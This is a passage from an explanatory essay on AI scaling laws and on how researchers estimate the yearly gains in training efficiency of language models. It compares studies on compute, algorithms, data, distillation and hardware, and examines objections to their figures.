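across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, which is a fall of about 3.4%. To halve the loss, the compute has to grow by a factor k such that

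$$k^{-0.05} = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = 2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

A million-fold increase in computing power takes 20 doublings, or 40 years at one doubling every two years. But spending on training has grown much faster than chips have improved. If compute grows fivefold a year, the same increase takes under nine years.

The philosopher Toby Ord called this "poor but predictable scaling" in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, and computer scientists would rarely consider such a problem tractable. According to Ord, AI companies were enthusiastic because they had a lot of room to increase spending and expected the benefits to be worth it. He told 80,000 Hours that developers have already halved the loss once, using a million times the compute, and could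 perhaps halve it once more.

The exponent of 0.05 describes the total loss, part of which no model can remove. Text is partly unpredictable, and Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that the curve must flatten before reaching zero. Later researchers therefore often added a floor, L∞:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A C^{-\alpha}$$

In 2022 a team at DeepMind estimated a floor of 1.69 on the loss of its Chinchilla models, which would mean that a loss of 3 could never be halved to 1.5. The part above the floor fell with an exponent of about 0.154, so halving that part takes only about 90 times the compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later work and finds this result compatible with an exponent of about 0.05. Nearly all studies still get about 0.05 when they fit a curve with no floor, and fitting the Chinchilla data that way gives about the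 same exponent.

Neither number is universal. The same paper's experiments fit better with two exponents, up to 0.2 for small training runs and about 0.03 for larger ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a scaling law as a description of the data over a limited range, outside which the slope may differ. Better methods have mostly lowered the whole curve without making it much steeper.

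Diminishing returns mean that each further improvement takes more compute than the last. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes the amount of computation a model needs from the energy used to perform it. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of energy each year and keeps adding to the compute it has used. Under Lu's formula, with an exponent of 0.063, the loss above the floor would fall by about 14% over ten years if efficiency stayed the same, and by about 25% if efficiency doubled every two years. Steady progress therefore requires either repeated gains in efficiency or budgets that keep multiplying.

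### What it would mean for software to match hardware

Gains in hardware and software can be compared by measuring both in compute. A new method that reaches the old loss with half the compute is equivalent to exactly one doubling of hardware. Either change on its own lowers the loss by only 3.4%, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. People who say that software has failed to match hardware often compare a chip's speed with a program's quality instead, but a chip that is a thousand times as fast and a program that is twice as good have no unit in common.

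This makes the comparison meaningful, but it doesn't show how much either gain matters. That depends on the measure of performance, and different measures can give very different curves for the same systems. Grace pointed out that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by some other. In machine translation, for example, an extra percentage point of accuracy is arguably worth much more at 90% than at 30%.

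Task length shows this well. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, considered a task of many steps in which any mistake is fatal. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the longest task it can finish with a 50% chance of success is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step that is about 69 steps, and at 99.5% it is about 138. The extra half a percentage point doubles the length of the task, but it also means halving the error per step, from 1% to 0.5%. If that error fell as slowly with compute as Kaplan's loss did, doubling the length would take a million times the compute.

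Real models don't fit the assumptions exactly. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on the first step. But accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained mistakes. Models that reasoned at length before answering avoided this problem. GPT-5, the best of those tested in 2025, completed more than 2,100 steps in one go.

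In a translation experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) found that people earned 16.1% more per minute for every tenfold increase in the training compute of the model they used. On Kaplan's curve, the same increase lowers the loss by about 11%. The earnings figure depends partly on the experimenters' pay scheme, which paid $10 for six satisfactory translations and a $2 bonus for each very good one.

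Economic value can also stay flat for years while error rates fall, and then rise quickly. Felten described a case on Freedom to Tinker (2018) in which people use whichever is more accurate, a person or a machine. If people make mistakes 5% of the time, a machine that improves from 40% to 6% adds no value, because nobody uses it. Once it reaches 4%, people use it for every decision, and each further reduction in errors adds value. Felten assumed that error rates fall exponentially, so most of the possible gain arrives fairly soon after the machine overtakes people. Half has arrived when the error rate reaches 2.5%, and three-quarters at 1.25%. The model leaves out cost. A cheaper machine can add value before it is as accurate as a person, as when somebody who would never have paid for a translator uses a free translation with some mistakes in it.

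## How the efficiency of training AI models is measured, and how fast it has risen

Suppose a developer needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss with last year's training recipe and only 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP with this year's. The new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, which is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed. If the developer then spends 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a run with the new recipe, the model should be about as good as the old recipe would have produced with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That larger number is the run's effective compute:

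$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{compute-equivalent gain} = (2 \times 10^{24}) \times 4 = 8 \times 10^{24}$$

The calculation assumes that a recipe which saves a factor of 4 in a small run saves the same factor in a run eight times as large. Most published estimates of progress make the same assumption, which may be badly wrong.

### Two ways to estimate the trend

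One way to measure how fast such gains accumulate is to fix a level of performance, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and track how quickly that minimum falls. This method needs very little theory, but few models perform close to any one level, and many developers don't publish how much compute they used.

The other way is to fit a formula that predicts performance from compute and release date, which lets a researcher use strong and weak models together. A simple version is

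$$S = k \ln F + b$$

where S is a model's score, F is its training compute, k is how strongly the score responds to extra compute when the recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the old score with less compute:

$$k \ln F_{\text{old}} + b = k \ln F_{\text{new}} + b + \Delta b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{F_{\text{old}}}{F_{\text{new}}} = e^{\Delta b / k}$$

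With Δb = 0.3 and k = 0.17, the compute needed falls about sixfold in a year. If k were half as large, that factor would be squared, to about 34. A moderate error in how much compute contributes therefore causes a very large error in how much software contributes, and most of the disagreement over these estimates comes from this sensitivity.

### Image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, used the fixed-level method, with AlexNet's accuracy as the level. AlexNet is the network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. On ImageNet, a standard test of labeling photographs, its five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from open-source code with little tuning, and counted the FLOP each one used to match that accuracy.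 EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much compute per pass.

This measurement is about as clean as any of its kind, but the figure of 44 still depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the step size shrank during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four.

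Hernandez and Brown thought 44 was probably too low as a measure of overall progress. The count starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself had gained over earlier methods. Nobody knows how much compute it would have taken to scale up an older program to the same accuracy. They also found faster progress elsewhere. In translation, a 2017 network matched a 2014 one with 61 times less compute. In Go, the compute needed fell eightfold in about a year, although that was the work of one research group rather than a whole field.

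The saving measured by the fixed-level method depends on which accuracy level is chosen, and more careful training can't remove this weakness. Suppose an old network never gets above 85% accuracy however long it trains. A new network might reach 70% with a fifth of the compute the old one needs, and 84% with a hundredth. At 86% the saving is infinite, because no amount of compute gets the old network there. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the rate Hernandez and Brown found could vary by about a factor of ten depending on how hard the chosen level was. However, Hernandez and Brown had repeated their measurement at a higher level, 92.9% accuracy, and got a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as before.

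Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a formula to published ImageNet results. They estimated that every nine months, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes the earlier figure of 16. Epoch AI, the research institute where both worked, summarized their findings as attributing roughly 45% of progress in image recognition to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

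### Language models

Two years later, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law with one term for the number of parameters N and one for the amount of training data D. They then treated each passing year as if it enlarged both:

$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\,\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N t}, \quad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D t}$$

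Here L is the loss, t is the time in years, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates that better methods add. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. According to the fit, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that predicted best together gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

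People often quote a more dramatic number from the same work, that better algorithms were worth 22,000 times more compute between 2014 and 2023. That number is an extrapolation, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues never found a saving of even 10,000 times between any two models in their data. Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty. Over nine years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 190 if it halved every 14.3 months, and by about 17 million if it halved every 4.5 months.

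Physical compute in the largest training runs grew about a million-fold over the same years. If both figures are right, effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold, and somewhat under two-thirds of its doublings came from using more physical compute. In a separate calculation that averaged over the different orders in which compute and algorithms could have improved, compute accounted for 60 to 95% of the performance gains and algorithms for 5 to 40%.

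The method can't separate a better algorithm from better training text, since either one lowers the loss for the same N and D. Despite the paper's title, it therefore estimates software progress, meaning algorithms and data together, as do nearly all later estimates.

### Estimates for recent models

Loss on a fixed collection of text is a poor measure of how well language models do the tasks people now use them for, and most tests of those tasks become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models) on a single scale. Examiners use a similar method to compare pupils who took different exams. If enough models have taken both an easy benchmark and a harder one, their results show how much harder the second is, so both can be placed on the same scale.

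They then used the formula S = k ln F + b. To find k, they needed groups of models that differed in compute but not in recipe. Only three groups had enough data, each a generation of Meta's Llama models in four sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b had risen by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year. Taken separately, the three Llama generations gave central estimates of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold a year, with a full range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Other ways of handling the same data gave central estimates between 2.7-fold and 20-fold.

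The highest recent estimate comes from the fixed-level method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute used to reach each of a series of scores on an index of benchmarks, among models released between 2023 and 2025. That compute fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median score level, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average of the levels. For the following year, the analysis predicted a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

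The "catch-up" rate is how fast developers can match what a leading model has already done, using less compute. Followers have advantages that leaders lack. For example, they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), and the large model's training compute usually isn't counted. Distillation lets a follower reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but it doesn't let a leader reach a new one. The catch-up rate is therefore the right number for predicting how soon smaller developers will be able to afford today's best capabilities, but it is probably too high for predicting how fast the best models will improve.

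Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) reached a lower figure by studying prices in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in 2024 and 2025, for the models that offered the best performance for their price. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and some from competition between companies. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which leave sellers little room for a markup because anyone can download and run them. After they also removed the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was a factor of 3.2 a year on a set of hard science questions and 3.3 on competition mathematics. The 90% intervals ran from about 1.4 to 8.

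When Gundlach and colleagues included open-weight models that were not the best value at their release, the factor fell to 1.9 for mathematics and 0.85 for science. The price of answering the science questions still fell by a factor of about 1.2 a year, but cheaper hardware alone would have lowered it more. All these numbers are for running models, not training them. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller network for longer, which does not make training cheaper. The agreement with the figure of about 3 times a year for language models up to 2023 may therefore be partly luck.

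In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the estimates and gave a best guess of 10 times a year for all of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho said the guess might change from day to day. The essay also lists an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) of 3 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. As a check, Ho compared two models that took about the same compute to train, OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020 and its gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does much better on a broad set of exam questions, which implies progress of about 2 to 5 times a year.

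The table puts the main estimates in the same unit, with halving times converted to yearly factors.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
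| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models, many benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 (for the next year) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running open-weight models, 2024–2025 | 3 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | All training of language models | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The later estimates are mostly higher. Progress may have sped up, but the later estimates also include things that the earlier ones left out, such as some of the gains from post-training (the further training that follows a language model's main run on text). Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates from different sources still differ by a factor of ten.

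### Objections to the estimates

The most serious statistical objection is that the formula Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted assumes that everyone training a model in a given year has equally good methods, when in fact methods differ between developers. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni (2026) attribute 14 to 18% of the differences in performance between language models to which company made them.

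Such differences would only add noise if they had nothing to do with how much compute and data each developer used. But Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much to use after seeing how good their methods are, and that this can push the estimate either way:

- If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the formula gives the data credit for what the methods did. It then understates software progress.
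- If developers with poor methods make up for them with more data, extra data looks less useful than it really is. The formula then credits the passage of time with gains that came from data, and overstates software progress.

The effect can be large. In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when better methods tended to be used with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and at 93% when they tended to be used with less (a correlation of −0.5).

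Whitfill found some evidence that the growth rate estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues is too high. In controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same, the part of the loss that depends on data falls with an exponent of about 0.37. In the historical data behind that estimate, the exponent is about 0.04. If selection explains the whole gap, the estimated growth rate is about nine times too high. A halving every 8.4 months would become a halving about every six years, which is progress of about 12% a year.

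Whitfill called this a first-pass argument, because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had put the gap down to the sizes of the models in their data. Ho's essay accepts that the objection could be devastating. But the later benchmark paper offers a rough check on it. When Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted compute and date together across all their models, which is the kind of fit Whitfill criticizes, they got a factor of 20 a year. When they took k from Llama models that shared a recipe, which removes most of the problem, they got 6. In terms of growth rates, the first figure is about 1.7 times the second. So the bias seems to run in the direction Whitfill suspected but to be much smaller than ninefold. (The check is only as good as the value of k, which comes from twelve models.)

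That shortage of data is itself a problem, because with the fixed-level method a single unusual model can produce an absurd result. One score level in the catch-up analysis implied progress of 30,000 times a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with roughly five times less compute. Compounded over a year, that rate would be 5¹², or about 240 million times. Taking the median across many levels keeps such cases from dominating, but it doesn't make up for the missing models. Ho replies that different methods all give rates of several times a year, and that this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The agreement is some evidence, but the recent studies rely on many of the same models and on the same institute's estimates of their compute, so they are less independent than they look.

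Post-training, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers, also makes efficiency hard to measure, because it has become much more important and developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Ho's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about a factor of 10 in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. A study of pre-training alone would miss this gain. But a researcher who counts the higher scores and leaves out the compute spent on post-training would attribute to software some gains that came from compute. The only general figure Ho found for the yearly gain from post-training was an informal estimate of 3 times from the AI company Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

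Developers may also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make scores rise faster than real ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published results with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored slightly higher on the first group, but the difference equaled less than three months of normal progress and could have been chance. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the test used only about ten benchmarks of each kind, and training for well-known benchmarks may also raise scores on similar obscure ones. Ho thinks the problem justifies only slightly more skepticism about fast progress.

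Compute and software have grown together throughout the period, so their effects are hard to separate with any method. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that some of the apparent software progress may have been possible only because compute was rising, since certain methods help large training runs far more than small ones. Measuring the same improvements at several scales would address this, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists such measurements among the data that researchers still lack.

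### Chips, budgets and the claim that software lags

Under Moore's law, a doubling every two years is a gain of 1.4 times a year, or about 11 times over the seven years in which the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold. Recent hardware has improved at about the same pace. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls by 30% a year, so a fixed budget buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. (The title of the source they cite instead describes a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which would be 1.3 times. The difference hardly matters here.)

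Every central estimate in the table is higher than that, so the old claim that software improves more slowly than hardware appears to be wrong for training neural networks, probably by a wide margin. The claim could still be right if the true rate is at the very bottom of the intervals, or if Whitfill's ninefold correction applies in full, but there is little evidence for either.

Up to 2023, software for language models improved by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which was faster than chips improved but slower than total compute grew. This is consistent with the finding that compute contributed more than algorithms to the progress of language models in that period. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4 a year over the last decade, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the figure at about 5.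 If chips supplied a factor of 1.4, the remaining factor of about 3 or more must have come mostly from spending more money, along with running the chips for longer and keeping them busier. The higher estimates of software progress for recent models, from a factor of 6 a year upward, would put software ahead of total compute as well.

Software may account for a growing share of the improvement in AI models. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better software would have produced about 0.3 units of that with no growth in training compute. That is a little over half, compared with 5 to 40% in the study of models up to 2023. The two studies measure performance very differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

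A forecast based on chips alone is far too low, even on a cautious estimate of software progress. If chips improved by a factor of 1.4 each year, spending tripled and software improved by a factor of 3, effective compute would grow by a factor of more than 300,000 over five years. Better chips alone would multiply it by about 5.

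## What the efficiency gains in language models consist of

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guessed that the compute needed for training falls tenfold every year. At that rate, it would have fallen about a million-fold between the release of GPT-2 in 2019 and the release of DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Ho thought this seemed crazy, because the two models don't look very different as algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 has newer versions of several components, but it is hard to see how they could add up to a factor of a million. Either the estimates are much too high, or most of the gain came from something other than a steady supply of better algorithms.

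### Taking a modern network apart

One way to find out what an innovation is worth is to remove it and see how much worse training gets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A Transformer lets each token draw information directly from every token before it. They put one older component at a time back into a network of 3.6 million parameters, retrained it, and calculated how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. (Researchers call such a test an ablation.)

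| Newer component | Older component | Compute saved by the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 times |
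| Cosine schedule for shrinking the step size | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 times |

If these savings were independent, they would multiply, but they overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted everything in the table except AdamW at once, multiplication predicted a factor of 3.55 and the measured factor was 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the type that dominated language modeling before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps what it needs in a memory of fixed size. For that whole step, multiplying the parts predicts a gain of 21.7, and the measured gain was 7.9. A likely reason is that researchers tune components to work together, so an old part does worse in a modern network than it did among parts of its own age. (The size of the overlap is uncertain. Individual training runs, as opposed to fitted curves,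 put the two measured gains at 2.7 and 5.9.)

Gundlach and colleagues then included rough figures from other studies for improvements they had not tested, mainly better training text and a design called mixture-of-experts. This brought the total gain to about 76-fold. The trend that Ho's team estimated for 2012 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain, nearly 300 times as large.

### Gains that grow with scale

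They attribute the gap to the biggest innovations saving more compute in larger training runs. These innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the run.

An example with made-up exponents shows how this can look like continuing progress. Suppose that the error of an old method falls as C^−0.05 and the error of a new one as C^−0.0625, and that the two tie at some compute C₀. To match an old-method run that used compute C, the new method needs a smaller amount C′:

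$$\left(\frac{C'}{C_0}\right)^{-0.0625} = \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-0.05} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C'}{C_0} = \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{0.8} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{0.2}$$

The new method saves nothing at C₀, but at 10,000 times C₀ it matches an old-method run that uses 100,000 times C₀, which is a tenfold saving. If developers took six years to scale their runs up by that factor of 10,000, an observer who compared each new model with the old method would record efficiency gains of 47% a year, even though nobody had come up with a new idea in that time.

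The real exponents differ by more than this. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to a few tens of millions of parameters. As compute increased, the part of the loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. Every tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its efficiency advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. A Transformer with early components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements barely changed the exponent.

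The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. The 2020 scaling laws implied that most extra compute should go into a larger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed in 2022 that model and data should grow at about the same rate. The correction improves efficiency very little at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the gain grows quickly with larger budgets. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests that the mistake survived for two years because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because exposing it took a series of expensive runs.

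Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the largest runs of 2023:

$$\underbrace{352}_{\text{LSTM to Transformer}} \times \underbrace{3.7}_{\text{model and data}} \times \underbrace{2.6}_{\text{everything else}} \approx 3{,}360$$

The three factors are rounded. Measured in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the difference could come from better data, small innovations that nobody counted, or errors in the exponents.

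These numbers come from the paper's November 2026 revision. The year-older original extrapolated to larger runs and gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, which other work still cites. For example, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025, and adds that the gain would have been only 155-fold if all training had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

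### How much the extrapolation can bear

The experiments stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the factor of 352 depends on extending two fitted lines across about five orders of magnitude. Ho's essay calls this extrapolation heroic. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain changes if the gap between the two exponents is 25% wider or narrower than they measured. It ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the lines are fixed to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million under a less favorable way of varying the exponents. So the experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but weak evidence of how large it had become by 2023.

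The result also depends on which LSTM represents the old method. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 672 models to compare xLSTM, an updated LSTM, with Transformers in the style of Meta's Llama 2. xLSTM reached a lower loss at every amount of training compute from about 10¹⁸ to almost 10²³ FLOP. (Some of the team work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM.) This suggests that LSTMs scaled badly partly because few people had worked on scaling them, though it doesn't undermine the historical comparison, since nobody had xLSTM in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs and accept that better tuning might narrow the gap with Transformers.

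Gundlach and colleagues, however, probably underestimated the gain from mixture-of-experts, which they counted as a constant factor of at most 2. This design divides parts of a network into many "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them, so the network can have many parameters without using them all for every token. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* and found that the gain grows with compute and exceeds 7 at 10²² FLOP. As a check, they trained a model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token, and it matched an ordinary model with 6.1 billion. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. But the reconstruction ends in 2023, when developers knew less than they did in 2025 about how to choose the number and size of experts.

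One of Byrnes's readers doubted that the published trend contains the mistake in the worked example, because the data behind it include models of different sizes from the same years. If a small Transformer from 2023 were no better than an equally small one from 2018, the fit should show no progress. This is right in principle, but the same reader conceded that later models in the data also tend to be larger. The fit therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of a steeper slope from the effect of a later date.

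If the gains do depend on scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate varies with the baseline and the training budget. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The series improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, provided that mixture-of-experts is worth a constant factor of 2. For someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that better algorithms gave a gain of perhaps 20 times over about a decade, while Moore's law alone would have given 32 times. So the old claim that software lags behind hardware may have been true for researchers with small budgets when it was false for the largest companies.

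### Better data

The other main candidate is better training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, released two years earlier, with practically the same architecture and training setup. The main difference was the training text. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic text (text generated by other models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. AI companies also pay experts to write questions and example answers, and two firms that organize this work, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion.

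Millidge compared the change to coaching a child for an exam. Llama 2 probably still retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't cover that. If this is right, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from aiming training at the abilities that benchmarks measure. This is useful to anyone who wants help with code, but it doesn't mean the network learns more from a given page of text.

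Millidge offered the argument as an impression from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new recipes on old and new data to see which change matters more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this experiment. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP to train networks on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

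As in the ablations, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Patel and Han estimate the combined gain at 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 times multiply to 44. Most of their benchmarks were multiple-choice questions, which probably favor the recent data collections because those are filtered for educational text. Their runs were also tiny by commercial standards, and they did not test synthetic data, which may be the most important kind of data progress.

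Filtering in particular may be less valuable in large runs than it appears in small ones. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained networks on a random sample of the web and on filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. A network of 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters than without. Networks with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample after enough passes through it. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a full web archive of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter might become the better choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is thousands of times more than today's largest runs use, so filtering still makes sense. But its advantage appears to shrink as compute grows, whereas the Transformer's advantage grew.

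Better data and scale-dependent innovations probably explain different estimates of the efficiency gains. The figure of 22,000 is based on measuring loss on fixed collections of ordinary text. Byrnes notes that curated training data helps only slightly there, so scale-dependent innovations seem a better explanation for that trend. Most of the higher estimates for recent years come from benchmarks, where targeted data helps much more. Ho adds that models kept improving during a year in which training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

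### Distillation

Distillation can produce large apparent savings in training compute if the compute used to train the original model isn't counted. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that learned from the outputs of the original, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, an apparent gain of more than 30 times. Because BERT had to be trained first, producing the first such model took about 103% of BERT's training compute. Everyone who trains a small model after that does save compute, as does everyone who runs one.

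Distillation may explain some of the wide differences between companies. After allowing for compute and release date, Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni estimated that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's small Phi models learned from large amounts of synthetic text, which is a more likely explanation for the gap than algorithms 26 times better than DeepSeek's. Among the best-performing models, 80 to 90% of performance came from the amount of compute, which fits the idea that distillation mostly helps smaller models catch up.

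Byrnes argues that distillation is also the main reason the price of running a model of fixed quality has fallen about threefold a year. A reader objected that distillation is a one-time gain, because once every company distills, small models can improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes's reply, which seems right about prices, was that this is enough to keep them falling. If this year's large model is a better teacher than last year's, a smaller student model can reach the old level of quality.

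Distillation can't explain every high estimate of training efficiency, though. Ho, Denain and colleagues removed known distilled models from their data and still found that the compute needed fell about sixfold a year.

Improvements in data and algorithms overlap. Another reader of Byrnes's post pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from games against itself. Its training data was synthetic, but a better algorithm produced that data, and most people would call this algorithmic progress.

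### Byrnes's breakdown and the case of nanochat

Byrnes, who admits to having no experience of training language models, sorts the progress since about 2018 into five kinds:

- **Better learning algorithms.** Apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, these have probably improved training by less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year.
- **Longer context windows.** Models can take in far more text at once. Byrnes considers this very important but found no way to quantify it.
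- **Optimizations for particular hardware.** These make a chip spend less time idle, or let it calculate with less precise numbers.
- **Better data**, including distillation.
- **Changes that are not really about efficiency**, such as training models to reason at length.

Hardware optimizations can only yield limited gains, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit. An early version of Byrnes's post allowed for gains of up to 20-fold. A reader replied with published figures for large training runs, which used 30% of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. Engineers worked hard in those years, but mostly to keep utilization from falling as they connected more and faster chips. Byrnes now agrees that gains from hardware optimizations can't compound year after year, though these optimizations can still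 speed up a careless first version considerably.

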